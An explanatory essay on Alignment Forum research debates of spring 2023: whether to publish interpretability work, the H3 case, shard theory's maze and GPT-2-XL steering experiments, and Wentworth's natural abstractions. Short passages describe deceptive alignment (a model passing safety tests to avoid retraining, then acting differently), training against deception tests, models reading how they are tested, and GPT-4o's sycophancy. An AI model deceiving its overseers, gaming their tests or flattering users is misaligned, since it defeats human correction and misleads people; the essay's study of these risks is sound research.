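# Research agendas on the Alignment Forum, March to May 2023

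## The Alignment Forum in spring 2023 and the dispute over publishing interpretability research

The AI Alignment Forum is a public website for technical work on alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers or users intend. For example, developers may want a chatbot to give accurate answers, but if they train it on users' ratings and users prefer flattery, it will learn to flatter. In the spring of 2023, researchers on the forum were debating several proposals, including shard theory, which concerns how a network comes to have aims, and John Wentworth's natural abstractions, which concerns whether different minds would learn the same concepts. Evan Hubinger wanted developers to show that they understood the models they trained, and other researchers were working out what to make of AutoGPT, a program that called a language model repeatedly to carry out a task.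 Researchers also debated whether they should post some of their findings in public at all.

The team behind LessWrong, an older discussion site with a strong interest in AI, launched the Alignment Forum in 2018. Anyone can read it, but few people can post to it directly. According to the forum's 2021 *Welcome & FAQ!*, it had about 50 to 100 members, who could post without review and promote other people's LessWrong posts to the forum. Everyone else had to submit a post and wait up to three days for a decision, though LessWrong published the post in the meantime, whatever the outcome. In a reply to *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership*, an administrator said that the forum accepts almost no membership applications and prefers to invite people. Every forum post also appears automatically on LessWrong, where professional AI developers can read it too.

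OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The model scored in about the top tenth of test-takers on a simulated bar exam, where its predecessor had scored in about the bottom tenth. OpenAI's technical report left out the model's size, architecture and training method, and gave competition and safety as the reasons. Later that month the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for six months. For researchers who already feared that time was short, the release made it more worrying that they might advance capabilities by accident. (Capabilities are what an AI system is able to do, whatever its aims.)

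Interpretability research tries to make sense of what happens inside neural networks. A forward pass is one run of a network from input to output, and a language model produces one token, a word or part of a word, per forward pass. The numbers that the network computes along the way are its activations, which vary with the input. Given "The capital of France is", a model computes thousands of activations before it puts a high probability on "Paris". Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain this process by working out what the network's internal parts compute. For instance, Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to add numbers modulo a prime and then recovered the algorithm it had learned. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, recalls that for decades most people thought nobody could do this for large models. He credits his colleague Christopher Olah with one of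 the first systematic attempts.

Much of the interest in interpretability comes from fear of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and testing because doing so serves aims its developers did not intend. Such a model might answer every safety question correctly to avoid being retrained, then act differently once in use. Examining its internal computation might reveal deception that tests of its outputs could miss.

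### Soares: open now, closed later

Nate Soares (2023), in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, made the worry conditional on the research succeeding. Soares led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that had worked on alignment for longer than almost anyone, and had often praised interpretability in public. In the April post, Soares still counted it among the best research that many people could pursue in small steps, guessed that the field was nowhere near insights that would improve capabilities much, and thought that closing the field now would stunt its growth.

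Soares expected that an interpretability programme good enough to matter would "start stumbling across serious capabilities improvements before it saves us", and would have to go private before that point. The argument depends on this order. If the safety benefits arrived first, or if both arrived together and the safety benefits were larger, there would be much less reason to go private. Soares offered the order as a guess, without arguing for it, and said the post was mainly meant to keep it respectable to say that a trade-off exists.

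Soares wanted researchers across several organisations to share their work freely with one another instead of publishing it openly, and to commit not to use what they learned to advance capabilities. Soares also thought it far more urgent to stop people publishing direct capabilities research. One commenter replied that going private would require non-disclosure agreements, central lists of trusted people and organisations, and perhaps a forum off the public internet. None of these existed. It is also hard to decide when to withhold a result, because the people who would have to notice that it had become dangerous also stand to gain from publishing it.

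### Hobbhahn and Chan: who should see what

In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan (2023) tried to turn the worry into practical advice. They posted it on 21 April, about a month before Hobbhahn announced the evaluation organisation Apollo Research. They began with the arguments for publishing. Alignment is probably hard enough to need many people, and people outside the inner circles cannot build on documents they never see. Researchers need publications to get jobs and grants. Conference papers draw in academics who would otherwise not know the field exists, and authors check their work more carefully when they expect critical readers.

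They weighed this against what they called capabilities externalities, the unintended help that safety research gives to people making AI more powerful. They described three routes for this help, each with different evidence.

An interpretability finding might improve models directly if a change that made a network easier to interpret also made it perform better. Hobbhahn and Chan knew of no such case. The closest was an Anthropic paper on an altered type of neuron that made networks somewhat more interpretable with almost no loss of performance.

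A finding might instead give someone else the idea for a new design. For example, two recent capabilities papers had cited Anthropic's work on induction heads as a core motivation, and their authors had confirmed this. An induction head is a component of a language model that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it, so a model that has read "Ada Lovelace" once will tend to follow the next "Ada" with "Lovelace".

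The remaining route was faster iteration. A tool that reliably showed whether a network had learned a concept would let engineers adjust the training, check the result and try again without waiting for slower tests. Hobbhahn and Chan gave no example of this having happened, but it is perhaps the easiest of the three routes to imagine, because such a tool would work as a debugger, which is useful whatever the engineers are building.

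They were not much reassured that interpretability had so far contributed little to capabilities. Most capabilities advances had come from high-level hunches and trial and error, but they suspected that interpretability tools become more useful for capabilities as they become more useful for alignment. If so, interpretability had contributed little only because its tools were still poor. They also expected a few findings to have most of the impact, good or bad, so publishing five minor results without harm would teach a researcher very little about what a major one would do. Their example was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. A breakthrough there might let researchers read large models properly, but it might also cut the computing power those models need tenfold.

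Two of their lesser worries were unrelated to capabilities. One was that if researchers published a good test for deception, companies might train their models against it until the models passed, and the test would then miss any kind of deception its makers had not thought of. The other was that future models might read descriptions of how people test them.

Hobbhahn and Chan recommended matching the audience to the finding. They ranked the options by reach: a private document for a few trusted colleagues, then a post on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, then a preprint on arXiv (the open repository that academics treat as the minimum for a real paper), then a conference. Since most of the direct benefit to alignment comes from a small group working on similar problems, a private document can capture a good part of it. They thought the Alignment Forum probably had the highest share of readers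 who care about alignment of any public venue, but a post there could still spread beyond its usual readers. Nanda's work on the modular-addition network, for example, had spread widely among academics after a Twitter thread about it went viral.

They advised caution about publishing foundational insights into how networks work, because publication can't be undone. They saw less risk in methods that only detect something in a network, and very little in papers that find another circuit of a known kind. They said newcomers working alone on a first project should not worry much.

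### Where the disagreement lay

Hobbhahn and Chan also included statements from other researchers, which together show that the participants agreed on more than the tone of the dispute suggests.

Lucius Bushnaq gave the strongest version of the premise that alignment and capabilities draw on the same knowledge. Bushnaq argued that to align a model and detect deception in it, one probably needs to understand language models well enough to write one by hand in the programming language C, without any training, that performs about as well as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Anyone who understood that much, Bushnaq argued, would probably also see how to build something far better, because people had found the existing architectures mostly by guesswork and had no reason to think them near the limit. A comment under Bushnaq's post compared this knowledge to quantum mechanics, which does not divide into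 a part for reactors and a part for bombs.

Stephen Casper, an interpretability researcher, noted as counterevidence that many techniques for making networks more interpretable, such as forcing information through a bottleneck or training a network to keep its concepts separate, make the network worse at its task. This is true, but it does not fully answer Bushnaq's argument, because Casper's examples are changes to a network and Bushnaq was talking about knowledge. An engineer can apply that knowledge to a different network whose performance has not been reduced.

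Nanda accepted most of the premise. He expected that if the field achieved its ambitious goals, the results would be valuable for both capabilities and alignment, and he thought the two were fairly closely correlated. But he disagreed with Bushnaq about how to respond, because he thought the important decision came before publication, when a researcher chose a project. He argued that most work that would be harmful to publish should not be done, and that researchers would produce less of it if they admired understanding rather than higher scores. Casper made a similar point about work too risky to publish. Nanda was willing to consider whether a result would directly help a capabilities researcher, but he thought it was hopeless to trace indirect effects, such as a stranger building on a general insight years later, and he saw newcomers making themselves miserable by trying. He wanted a large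 field with many academics, which meant accepting people who were excited about capabilities.

Bushnaq responded to the same prospect by arguing for early preparation for secrecy. Researchers at different organisations had no trusted way to exchange sensitive results, and he feared they would have to build one hurriedly near the end, when they could least spare the time. The two positions are compatible, because researchers could publish nearly everything for the time being and still set up confidential channels, which is roughly what Soares had proposed. Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, saw less need for any of this. He favoured publishing almost all mechanistic interpretability work and thought many other things were more worrying. He suspected that the objectors were relying more on a rule against contributing to capabilities than on an estimate of the consequences.

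In the comments, James Payor made the clearest case against publishing interpretability research openly now. He argued that whole classes of interpretability work make architectures easier to improve, and that researchers who seek prestige in the wider machine-learning field will get the most for work that speeds the field up. He thought Anthropic's work on transformer circuits was excellent but that publishing it had probably done harm. For recruiting, he preferred invitation-only workshops.

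Everyone agreed that far more people work on capabilities than on interpretability, but some of the argument was about whether this favored publishing. One commenter thought it did, since a paper can speed up a tiny field a great deal while hardly affecting a huge one. Payor drew the opposite conclusion, because the larger field has more people ready to exploit whatever is published. Which of them is right depends on how easily engineers can use an interpretability result to build a better model, which was the subject of the longest exchange under the post.

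A critic of open publication claimed that Olah's articles were among the most widely used readings in machine-learning courses, and predicted that top practitioners, if surveyed, would rank several of them among the ten or hundred most useful things for an engineer to read. The commenter who favoured publishing replied that courses choose what is interesting and well presented, while working engineers need to know about debugging and software libraries. This commenter offered an even bet that nothing by Olah would make the top ten, but the critic asked for two to one. Neither produced a survey, so the exchange settles little, though the critic's reluctance to bet on the top ten at even odds suggests less confidence than the opening claim did. Both thought that publication norms could substantially affect the pace of capabilities progress, but they disagreed about whether the harm to interpretability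 research from greater caution would outweigh the benefit.

The most concrete objection to secrecy came from a commenter, 1a3orn, in a reply to Soares. 1a3orn argued that people who think secrecy has little downside picture interpretability as a theoretical problem that one brilliant insight will solve. If it instead consists of tools, 1a3orn argued, a closed group cannot match public development, because tools get better when thousands of people use them, complain about them and fix them, as happened with open-source neural network libraries. 1a3orn granted that good public tools would probably speed up capabilities, but preferred that in five years the world be six months further ahead and everyone be able to look inside their models. This is a better argument than the general appeal to openness, because 1a3orn acknowledges the drawback and accepts it. It has less force for the finding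 that worried Hobbhahn and Chan most, a single foundational insight, which can be dangerous without a community of users.

### The H3 case

The evidence that interpretability had ever helped capabilities consisted of those two papers on new architectures. In September 2023, LessWrong users re-examined the more important one, which introduced the H3 ("Hungry Hungry Hippos") architecture. The paper had come out in December 2022, and Chan said in the discussion that alarm about it on Twitter had helped prompt the April post. The discussion therefore looked more closely at known evidence and did not add a new case.

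H3 was an attempt to do without attention, the mechanism by which a standard language model compares every token in a text with every other. Attention requires computation that grows with the square of the text's length, so doubling the length quadruples the computation. State-space models carry a running summary of the text forward from token to token, and their computation grows only slightly faster than the length, but they were worse at language. To find out why, H3's designers borrowed from Anthropic's account of induction heads and built small artificial tests in which a model had to recall what had followed a given token earlier in a sequence. Existing state-space models did badly on these tests, so the designers built a new layer that could store earlier tokens and compare them with later ones. A model built from these layers came close to a standard model at predicting ordinary text,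 and a small hybrid that kept two layers of attention did slightly better than the standard model. A later architecture, Hyena, built on H3 and drew on the same Anthropic work.

So engineers used a description of one mechanism in existing models to work out what a rival design lacked, which is a real example of the second route. It also counts against the idea that danger comes only with deep understanding, since nobody had to understand a whole language model to make use of induction heads.

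Chan did not think the case should change anyone's mind much. Researchers had credited interpretability with improvements before, but as far as Chan knew, none had reached the best models or held up at larger scale. Chan added that a single improvement that did hold up could matter a great deal, so this record is only weakly reassuring. Later developments weaken Chan's view slightly. Mamba, a state-space architecture released in December 2023, reused part of the H3 design, and Nvidia and other companies have since released language models that combine Mamba layers with attention. After several rounds of redesign, it is hard to say how much of the credit belongs to induction heads.

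In September, another participant objected that people who dismissed interpretability's effect on capabilities for lack of results should apply the same standard to its effect on alignment. The one new alignment method this participant could name was steering models by adding to their activations, which had come out of experiments on a maze-solving network. Chan replied that most mechanistic work aimed at general understanding, and that it was unfair to judge it by methods it had not set out to produce. Doubts continued in December 2023, when *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a LessWrong dialogue, opened with the view that attempts to reverse-engineer models were not yet useful and left much of the models' performance unexplained.

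### What the laboratories did, and what came of it

Anthropic, which one commenter described as the biggest publisher of interpretability research, had a publication policy by the time of the dispute. Olah wrote in a LessWrong comment that the company did not consider any research area "blanket safe to publish". Staff weighed the expected safety benefit of each release against the risk of speeding up capabilities, and hard cases went to a formal review. Olah declined to say what the company regarded as safe because he thought a detailed discussion would be irresponsible. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how often the review has blocked a release.

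The dispute did not stop work on superposition. That May, Anthropic's interpretability team posted *Circuits Updates* (2023), a collection of early notes like those a colleague might present at a lab meeting. One note discussed attacking superposition with dictionary learning, a method that breaks activations down into a large set of simpler patterns, only a few of which are active at a time. Hobbhahn and Chan had used superposition as their example of a breakthrough that could do both good and harm, but they had noted that a solution of this sort was less likely to advance capabilities than a deeper insight into how models work.

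Two years later, interpretability's contributions to capabilities were also being used to defend the field. Christopher Potts (2025) wrote *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* for a meeting that Anthropic and the interpretability company Goodfire were organising. The essay answered people who thought the field useless, so Potts had a strong incentive to list its contributions to better models. Potts credited the study of induction heads with contributing to H3 and a later architecture, BASED. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus had used a method for tracing a network's decisions to build a leading image classifier. Potts also cited research on how models keep track of word order, which led to schemes that made very long inputs possible.

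As that last example shows, Potts defines interpretability broadly enough to include any careful analysis of how networks learn and behave. By that definition, interpretability has obviously improved models, since few people improve a system without studying it. The forum was concerned with a narrower claim in 2023, and Potts's main evidence that mechanistic work on language models has led to better models is again induction heads.

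Potts was much less positive about safety and could point to no success story there. When a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed it from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, analysis of the model's internals played no part. If Potts is right about both capabilities and safety, interpretability had by 2025 helped capabilities somewhat and safety hardly at all, which is close to what Payor feared. Potts nevertheless recommended that the field attract more recruits by improving more models and moving some effort away from safety. Nanda had said in 2023 that he would be sad to see a field in which improving models was the high-status thing to do.

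Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, disputed this premise on LessWrong in late 2025. He doubted that even a full understanding of a GPT model would make training much more efficient, and thought the same effort spent on ordinary capabilities research would achieve vastly more. In his view, the understanding that saves computing power is at a different level of abstraction from the understanding that explains how a model will behave in new situations. If he is right, these are not the single body of knowledge that Bushnaq described. Some well-known advances seem to fit Gao's view. Researchers found the Chinchilla scaling rules of 2022, which changed how much text developers use to train a model of a given size, by correcting the method of an earlier study, without needing to look inside a network.

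Gao's research also supports Casper's point about trade-offs. His team had published a method that trains models with most of their internal connections set to zero, which leaves circuits clean enough to follow. According to the team's paper, training these models takes 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as training normal ones. Gao later called this figure quite pessimistic, since the team had not tried very hard to make the method efficient, but he did not expect it ever to become as efficient as the standard one. Competitors would therefore not adopt it to get ahead.

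H3 still counts against Gao's view, because a finding about mechanisms contributed to a more efficient design. But it is one case in several years of open publication, which suggests that the people who kept publishing in 2023 were right about the size of the immediate risk. This is much weaker evidence about Soares's prediction, which concerned a field that had succeeded. The public record is also biased, because a laboratory that found a large efficiency gain by studying its own models' internals would have strong commercial reasons to keep it secret.

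## Shard theory and the experiments on a maze-solving network and GPT-2

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out shard theory in 2022 to explain how people come to have values, and also applied it to neural networks. A shard is a learned influence on decisions that is active in situations similar to those where it previously led to reward. An attempt to test the theory led to a method of steering a model by adding to its activations, which one participant in the publishing dispute called interpretability's only new alignment method.

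*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the Berkeley institute where Turner then worked, gives the example of someone who tells a joke and makes a friend smile. The smile activates the brain's reward system, and the brain then strengthens the thoughts that came before the reward, such as the decision to see the friend or tell the joke. If this happens often enough, it builds a friendship shard, which affects what the person does around friends but has little effect on how they fill in a tax return.

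Reinforcement learning trains a network in a similar way. When the network does well, it receives a reward, and an algorithm strengthens the computations that led to the reward. According to the LessWrong page *Shard Theory*, those computations then become more likely to run again on similar inputs. Training should therefore produce several influences on the network's behavior, each tied to particular circumstances, and someone who knows when the network was rewarded should be able to predict which influence will be active in a given situation.

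Much of the earlier alignment work pictured an agent that scores every outcome on a single scale and takes the action that leads to the highest score. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Pope for the podcast AXRP (2023), described the alternatives as "ruthless coherent utility optimization" and "a mishmash of contextually activated desires". An agent made of shards can still plan and weigh consequences, but Turner claimed that it does not do so for one objective that stays the same in every situation.

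This matters for safety because an agent that maximises a slightly wrong objective may sacrifice everything the objective leaves out. David Udell argued in *Shard Theory: An Overview* that alignment would instead be a matter of degree, so training that instilled only some of the intended values could still preserve a great deal.

### A mouse that sometimes ignores the cheese

Turner's team looked for shards in a network that moves a mouse through a maze. Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained the network for their research on goal misgeneralisation, in which a model stays competent in new situations but pursues something its developers did not intend. The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which process a picture patch by patch. It receives an image of the whole maze and has no memory of earlier steps. In training, the mouse started at the bottom left, the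 cheese was somewhere in the top-right 5×5 squares, and only reaching the cheese earned a reward. By the end of training, the mouse reached the cheese almost every time.

When the cheese can be anywhere, the mouse goes to it in some mazes but ignores it and heads for the top right in others. In *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, Turner, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tried to predict which would happen. They used mazes with a decision square, a fork where the routes to the cheese and the top-right corner split. They fitted a logistic regression, a formula that turns a weighted sum of measurements into a probability, to the mouse's behaviour in 8,000 mazes. When tested on 2,000 more, it predicted correctly in 83.3% of them. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right in 69.1%, so the regression removed almost half of the errors.

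The strongest of the four useful measurements was the distance from the cheese to the top-right corner. In one maze the mouse went four squares out of its way for cheese near the corner, and in another it did not go even two squares out of its way for cheese farther from the corner. Shard theory predicts this, because cheese near the corner resembles the cheese in the training mazes. The mouse was also less likely to fetch the cheese when the path to it from the fork was long, as almost any theory would predict.

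The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese was a better test. An agent that only wanted its reward soon would respond to the number of steps to the cheese, even if the cheese was just behind a wall. Turner had proposed checking this before the project began, and he correctly predicted that straight-line distance would matter even after the regression accounted for path length. But the network's architecture may also explain the result. Convolutional layers combine neighbouring parts of a picture first, so such a network might respond more to nearby cheese whatever its history of rewards.

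The evidence for this effect was also the least secure. When the team repeated the analysis in April on 10,000 more runs, straight-line distance did not improve predictions in some regressions, and they rated the evidence for it as weak. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) were more confident in the paper that followed, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, and reported mostly consistent findings across more than a dozen networks trained with the cheese in different regions.

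The fourth measurement was the distance from the fork to the corner. The team expected the mouse to choose the cheese less often as this distance grew, because forks far from the corner would look less like the situations in which it had earned rewards. The regression showed the opposite. One reader thought this made sense, since a distant corner should attract the mouse less. Another warned that when measurements are correlated, a regression can give their coefficients the wrong sign, and the April analysis concluded that the effect was a statistical artefact. The paper used only the other three measurements, on about 5,000 mazes, and reached 82.4% accuracy against a baseline of 71.4%.

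### The cheese vector

The team also changed the network's behavior by editing its activations as it ran. Turner's first idea was to show it the same maze with and without cheese, and to subtract the second set of activations from the first to get a "cheese vector". The post explains this with an imaginary layer that has only two activations. If they are (1, 3) with cheese and (0, 2) without, the cheese vector is (1, 3) − (0, 2) = (1, 1). If the layer's activations are (4, 2) when the mouse is farther along, subtracting the cheese vector leaves (3, 1), and the rest of the forward pass continues from there. The real edit took place about halfway through the network, at a layer with 128 channels. Each channel is a 16×16 grid, so the real cheese vector has 128 × 16 × 16 = 32,768 numbers.

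At the starting square, the subtraction gives exactly the activations for a maze without cheese. The team computed the vector once, with the mouse at the start, and subtracted it at every later step, where the match is no longer exact. Across 100 mazes, this made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the fork. Adding random numbers of similar size made its movements somewhat incoherent, so the effect of subtracting the cheese vector was more than general disruption.

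A vector from one maze usually failed in another, but it often worked when the cheese was close to its original position. For example, the vector from maze 0 did nothing in maze 3 but worked in maze 795, where the cheese was in the same place. Peli Grietzer proposed that subtracting the vector hides the cheese at one location. This would also explain why adding the vector did very little, since the network could already detect the cheese. The explanation is incomplete, because the edited network sometimes behaved differently from the original in a maze with no cheese.

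Turner nevertheless thought that similar arithmetic might change a language model's values, for example by adding a "niceness vector". He had estimated a 60% chance that it could quickly remove or modify the model's values, lowered the estimate to 35% when other vectors failed in the maze, and raised it to 65% after further results.

### Moving the target

Grietzer looked through the channels that the cheese vector affected and found that channel 55 had positive values where the cheese was and negative values elsewhere. Turner guessed that moving the positive values would move the mouse. The team set a single activation in the channel to +5.5, and the mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked best for targets near the route to the top-right corner. Turner roughly estimated that edits to about eleven activations would succeed half the time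 for targets in the top left of the largest mazes and 14% of the time for targets in the bottom right.

The team found eleven channels that visibly tracked the cheese. Mini and colleagues measured control as the geometric mean of the probabilities that the mouse would take each step of the direct path to a target. In 13×13 mazes this was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. Moving the real cheese worked even better, which suggests that the network also tracked it in ways they had not found.

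The team tested what the eleven channels carried by replacing the channels' activations with those from another maze, as in causal scrubbing, a method for testing explanations of a network. If the channels carried only the cheese's location, the swap should not affect the mouse's moves when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, even if the walls differed. The March results supported this only slightly. The swap changed the probabilities of the mouse's moves by 0.88% on average when the cheese was in the same place and by 1.26% when it was not, a smaller gap than Turner had expected.

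Those averages covered the whole maze and could hide a large change at an important fork. Mini and colleagues therefore looked at decision squares in 200 mazes. The swap changed the most likely move in 40% of cases when the cheese locations differed and in 11% when they matched, so the channels seem to carry mainly the cheese's location. A follow-up from July 2023, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy*, looked at the network's last convolutional layer, where many channels correspond to a direction of movement. These channels led to the cheese when it was in the training region, but often towards the top right when it was elsewhere.

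### Steering GPT-2-XL

In May 2023 Turner's team tried the same approach on GPT-2-XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. For each token the model has a list of 1,600 activations, which its 48 layers update in turn. The team ran the model on "Love", recorded the activations just before layer 6, did the same for "Hate", and subtracted the second set from the first. The difference, like the cheese vector, is a steering vector, which one can add to or subtract from the activations in later forward passes. They multiplied it by five and added it near the start of the prompt "I hate you because", again just before layer 6. The model called the reader a coward without the vector, but wrote "a wonderful person" with it. Earlier researchers had found steering vectors for language models by optimisation, whereas this method needed only two words and two forward passes.

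The team chose its examples from the best of three attempts, so it also needed a less selective test. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. If pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token of an N-token text, perplexity is exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ). A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20, as if it were guessing among 20 equally likely tokens.

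The team asked GPT-4 for essays on the wedding industry and the shipping industry, then measured GPT-2-XL's perplexity on each sentence. They made a vector from "weddings" minus a blank space and added it before layer 16. Perplexity on the wedding sentences fell to 0.875 times its normal value, while perplexity on unrelated sentences barely changed, at 0.994 times. Putting the word "weddings" in front of each sentence instead gave 0.890 for the wedding sentences and 1.132 for the unrelated ones. So the vector improved the model's predictions of text about weddings slightly more than the extra word did, without making its predictions of other text worse. Adding the vector before layer 9 or earlier, however, harmed the model's predictions about shipping.

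Several other attempts failed. "Love" did not make the text loving unless the team subtracted something from it. "Anger" minus "Calm" made the model abusive, but a lower-case version of the same pair had little effect. The team spent about an hour looking for a vector that would make the model speak French and did not find one. A reader then succeeded with the smallest GPT-2 by using sentences that switched from English to French partway through, although the French was mostly nonsense. The team could push GPT-2-XL towards a topic, but they got gibberish when they tried to give it a conditional instruction, which was to follow the word "goose" with a set phrase.

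Versions of the later paper differ on how well the method compares with others. The fifth arXiv version, *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023), claims state-of-the-art results for reducing toxicity and for turning negative film reviews positive. The ICLR 2025 version, which co-author Gavin Leech hosts under the original title, *Activation Addition* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023), withdraws this claim and says that the method "does not achieve SOTA" (state of the art). This is the later text, since it explains that the method had at first seemed to be the best, but that stronger methods had since appeared and this one had done poorly on another dataset.

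The new figures support the more modest conclusion. On a standard set of prompts, steering reduced toxicity by 20%, while the best competing method reduced it by 29%. On text from the message board /pol/, steering reduced toxicity by 6% and the best competing method by 37%, and steering raised the perplexity of the output from 19.3 to 48.0. Steering turned 35% of negative reviews positive, compared with 25% for an ordinary prompt and 46% for the best method. It had almost no effect on the model's answers to unrelated factual questions.

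Steering still became a popular research subject. After Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude, a version of its model steered to keep bringing up the bridge, Turner returned to the March post to take credit for predicting that the technique would matter. *Steering off Course* (2025) reported that many models did not improve with the steering methods tested, and some got worse. Hao et al. (2025), in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, found that steering was reliable only in contexts like those used to make the vector, and that adversarial inputs could reverse its effect. They also found that steering degraded larger models less. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that steering takes little compute and usually needs less data than retraining a model, but mainly examines why it is unreliable.

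### How far the experiments support shard theory

One reader of the March post did not see how it related to shard theory. Turner replied that the theory predicts several goals that are active in different contexts, that the history of rewards can be used to predict when each will be active, and that each goal consists of smaller parts that researchers can manipulate separately. The team had looked for shards, and he thought they had found them. He also said he would not have tried the project without the theory, which makes the theory a useful source of experiments but is not much evidence that it is true.

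The edits to channel 55 are also weak evidence. Another reader asked why the team saw the channel as part of a motivation when it might just hold the network's belief about where the cheese was. An agent whose only goal was cheese would also go to the wrong place if someone changed that belief. Grietzer replied that different channels seemed to start different computations, each favouring the cheese under slightly different conditions. Turner added that any motivation will look purely mechanical once researchers break it into small enough parts. He is probably right, but if so, redirecting the mouse cannot show whether the network has a collection of shards or a single goal.

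GPT-2-XL is even less informative, because OpenAI trained it to predict text, without rewards. The team reasoned that the current situation determines which shards are active and that a network represents that situation in its activations, so editing the activations should turn shards on and off. But adding a vector to the activations could make a model talk about weddings even if the model had no goals. The team accepted that its method might change little more than style.

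The mouse's behaviour is better evidence. A mouse that pursued only cheese would have gone to it wherever it was, and one that headed only for the corner would not have made a detour for it. Turner also pointed out that going to the corner would not have maximised reward even in training, since the cheese could be on any of 25 squares in that area. He thought this refuted the most confident claims that training selects goals for maximising reward, though a commenter doubted that anyone believed them. Training did not produce a consistent cheese-seeker because a mouse that went to the top right and then to any cheese nearby would have earned every reward. This habit depends on context, as shard theory predicts, but nothing in training discouraged it, so the experiment does not show whether it would survive training that did.

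The team was also less successful at predicting the goals than it first thought. It had expected one goal for the cheese and one for the top right, and treated mazes that fitted neither as exceptions. Turner, Grietzer and colleagues called this a mistake and wrote that the agent's goals were "richer" than those two. When another researcher later removed the walls and the cheese, the mouse clearly preferred the corner only when the mouse was near an edge. These results fit the claim that the network has no single goal, but they weaken the claim that researchers can tell from the rewards which goals it has. If researchers can explain every exception by adding another shard, the theory is hard to refute, and its supporters had not defined a shard precisely enough to prevent this.

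Researchers have since begun to study how training affects the values of language models. The Kempner Institute's *Using Cognitive Models to Reveal Value Trade-offs in Language Models* describes a project that uses models of human behaviour from cognitive science to examine how training decisions affect the way a language model weighs competing values, such as pleasing a user and telling the truth.

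Another objection to the maze results was that better learning algorithms would produce purer reward-seekers. A commenter suggested training DreamerV3, which learns a model of its environment, on the same mazes, and offered an even bet that it would find the cheese in more than 90% of test mazes. Turner said he would be somewhat surprised by that result and very surprised by 99%. Neither had run the experiment. Turner did not think the original network was too weak, because one with a quarter as many channels per layer had also learned to get the cheese every time in training. Even a network trained with cheese anywhere in a 15×15 region sometimes went to the corner. He also argued that the most capable systems, language models, were improving largely through more data and parameters and did not depend on sophisticated reinforcement learning. Developers have since given these models far more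 reinforcement learning, though often with fairly simple algorithms, so his argument is less reassuring now.

Newer language models also write out their reasoning before they act, which gives researchers an imperfect view of how they make decisions. This prompted the LessWrong discussion *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*. The opening question listed claims to reconsider, including one that shards capable of acting like agents will seize power. One participant answered that shard theory describes current language models fairly well and is right that they are not maximisers, but called it "dangerously incomplete" as a guide to future ones. This participant expected that, by default, a system that starts as a collection of shards would become more coherent as it gets more intelligent and reflects on what it wants. Other critics had complained that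 shard theorists neglected how a rational agent might emerge from many shards. Turner later wrote that he had got stuck and burned out before he could take the theory beyond its basics.

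## Wentworth's natural abstractions and the critique of March 2023

Pope and Turner wanted to explain how training gives a network its aims. John Wentworth was working on the prior question of whether the network's concepts would resemble people's at all. If nothing inside an AI system corresponds to a person's welfare, developers will struggle to make the system care about anyone's welfare, or to check whether it does. Wentworth had worked on the problem for over three years, mostly through examples and rough proofs spread across many LessWrong posts. In *Natural Abstractions* (16 March 2023), Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner sorted his claims, wrote out two of the proofs in full and criticised the programme. They had confirmed their understanding with him and shown him a draft.

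An abstraction is a summary that throws away most of the detail about something and keeps what is useful for prediction. A mouse running from a cat has to track the cat's position and direction, but it can ignore the movement of each hair, because noise swamps any effect of the hairs before it reaches the mouse. Other animals near the cat are in much the same situation, so they should arrive at a similar summary. A natural abstraction is one that many different minds would learn to use.

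Chan, Lang and Jenner separated two hypotheses that people often treated as one. The universality hypothesis is that many minds learn similar abstractions. The redundant information hypothesis is that those abstractions are functions of redundant information, which an observer can recover from many separate parts of a system.

Their main example was a rotating gear. Anyone who measures the average motion of the atoms in a small patch, and knows how far the patch is from the axle, can work out how fast the whole gear is turning. Any other patch gives the same answer, so the information is redundant. The thermal motion of a single atom can't be recovered from distant patches. This would explain why people have a concept of rotational speed but not of one particular atom's jitter. Redundancy alone doesn't explain which concepts people use, however. The gear's temperature is also redundant, and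 so is three times its speed plus twice its temperature, but nobody uses that combination. The universality hypothesis therefore also includes the claim that the abstractions minds use form a roughly discrete set.

If the universality hypothesis is true, AI systems should contain simple representations of many human concepts, and researchers who look inside them are more likely to recognise what they find. In the best case, human values are natural abstractions too. Most advanced systems would then learn them, and alignment would largely consist of directing a system toward a concept it already had. If the hypothesis is false, developers may first have to make their systems use human concepts.

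### The Telephone Theorem

Wentworth's early result about which information survives over a distance uses mutual information. The entropy of a variable, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), measures uncertainty in bits, and a fair coin flip has one bit of entropy. The mutual information between X and Y, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), is how many bits learning Y reduces uncertainty about X by, on average.

The Telephone Theorem concerns a chain of variables M₁ → M₂ → M₃ and so on, in which each depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it, as in the game of telephone. Let fₙ(Mₙ) be the probabilities that someone who sees only Mₙ should give to the possible values of M₁. The theorem states that fₙ(Mₙ) contains everything Mₙ reveals about M₁ and converges to a limit as the chain gets longer.

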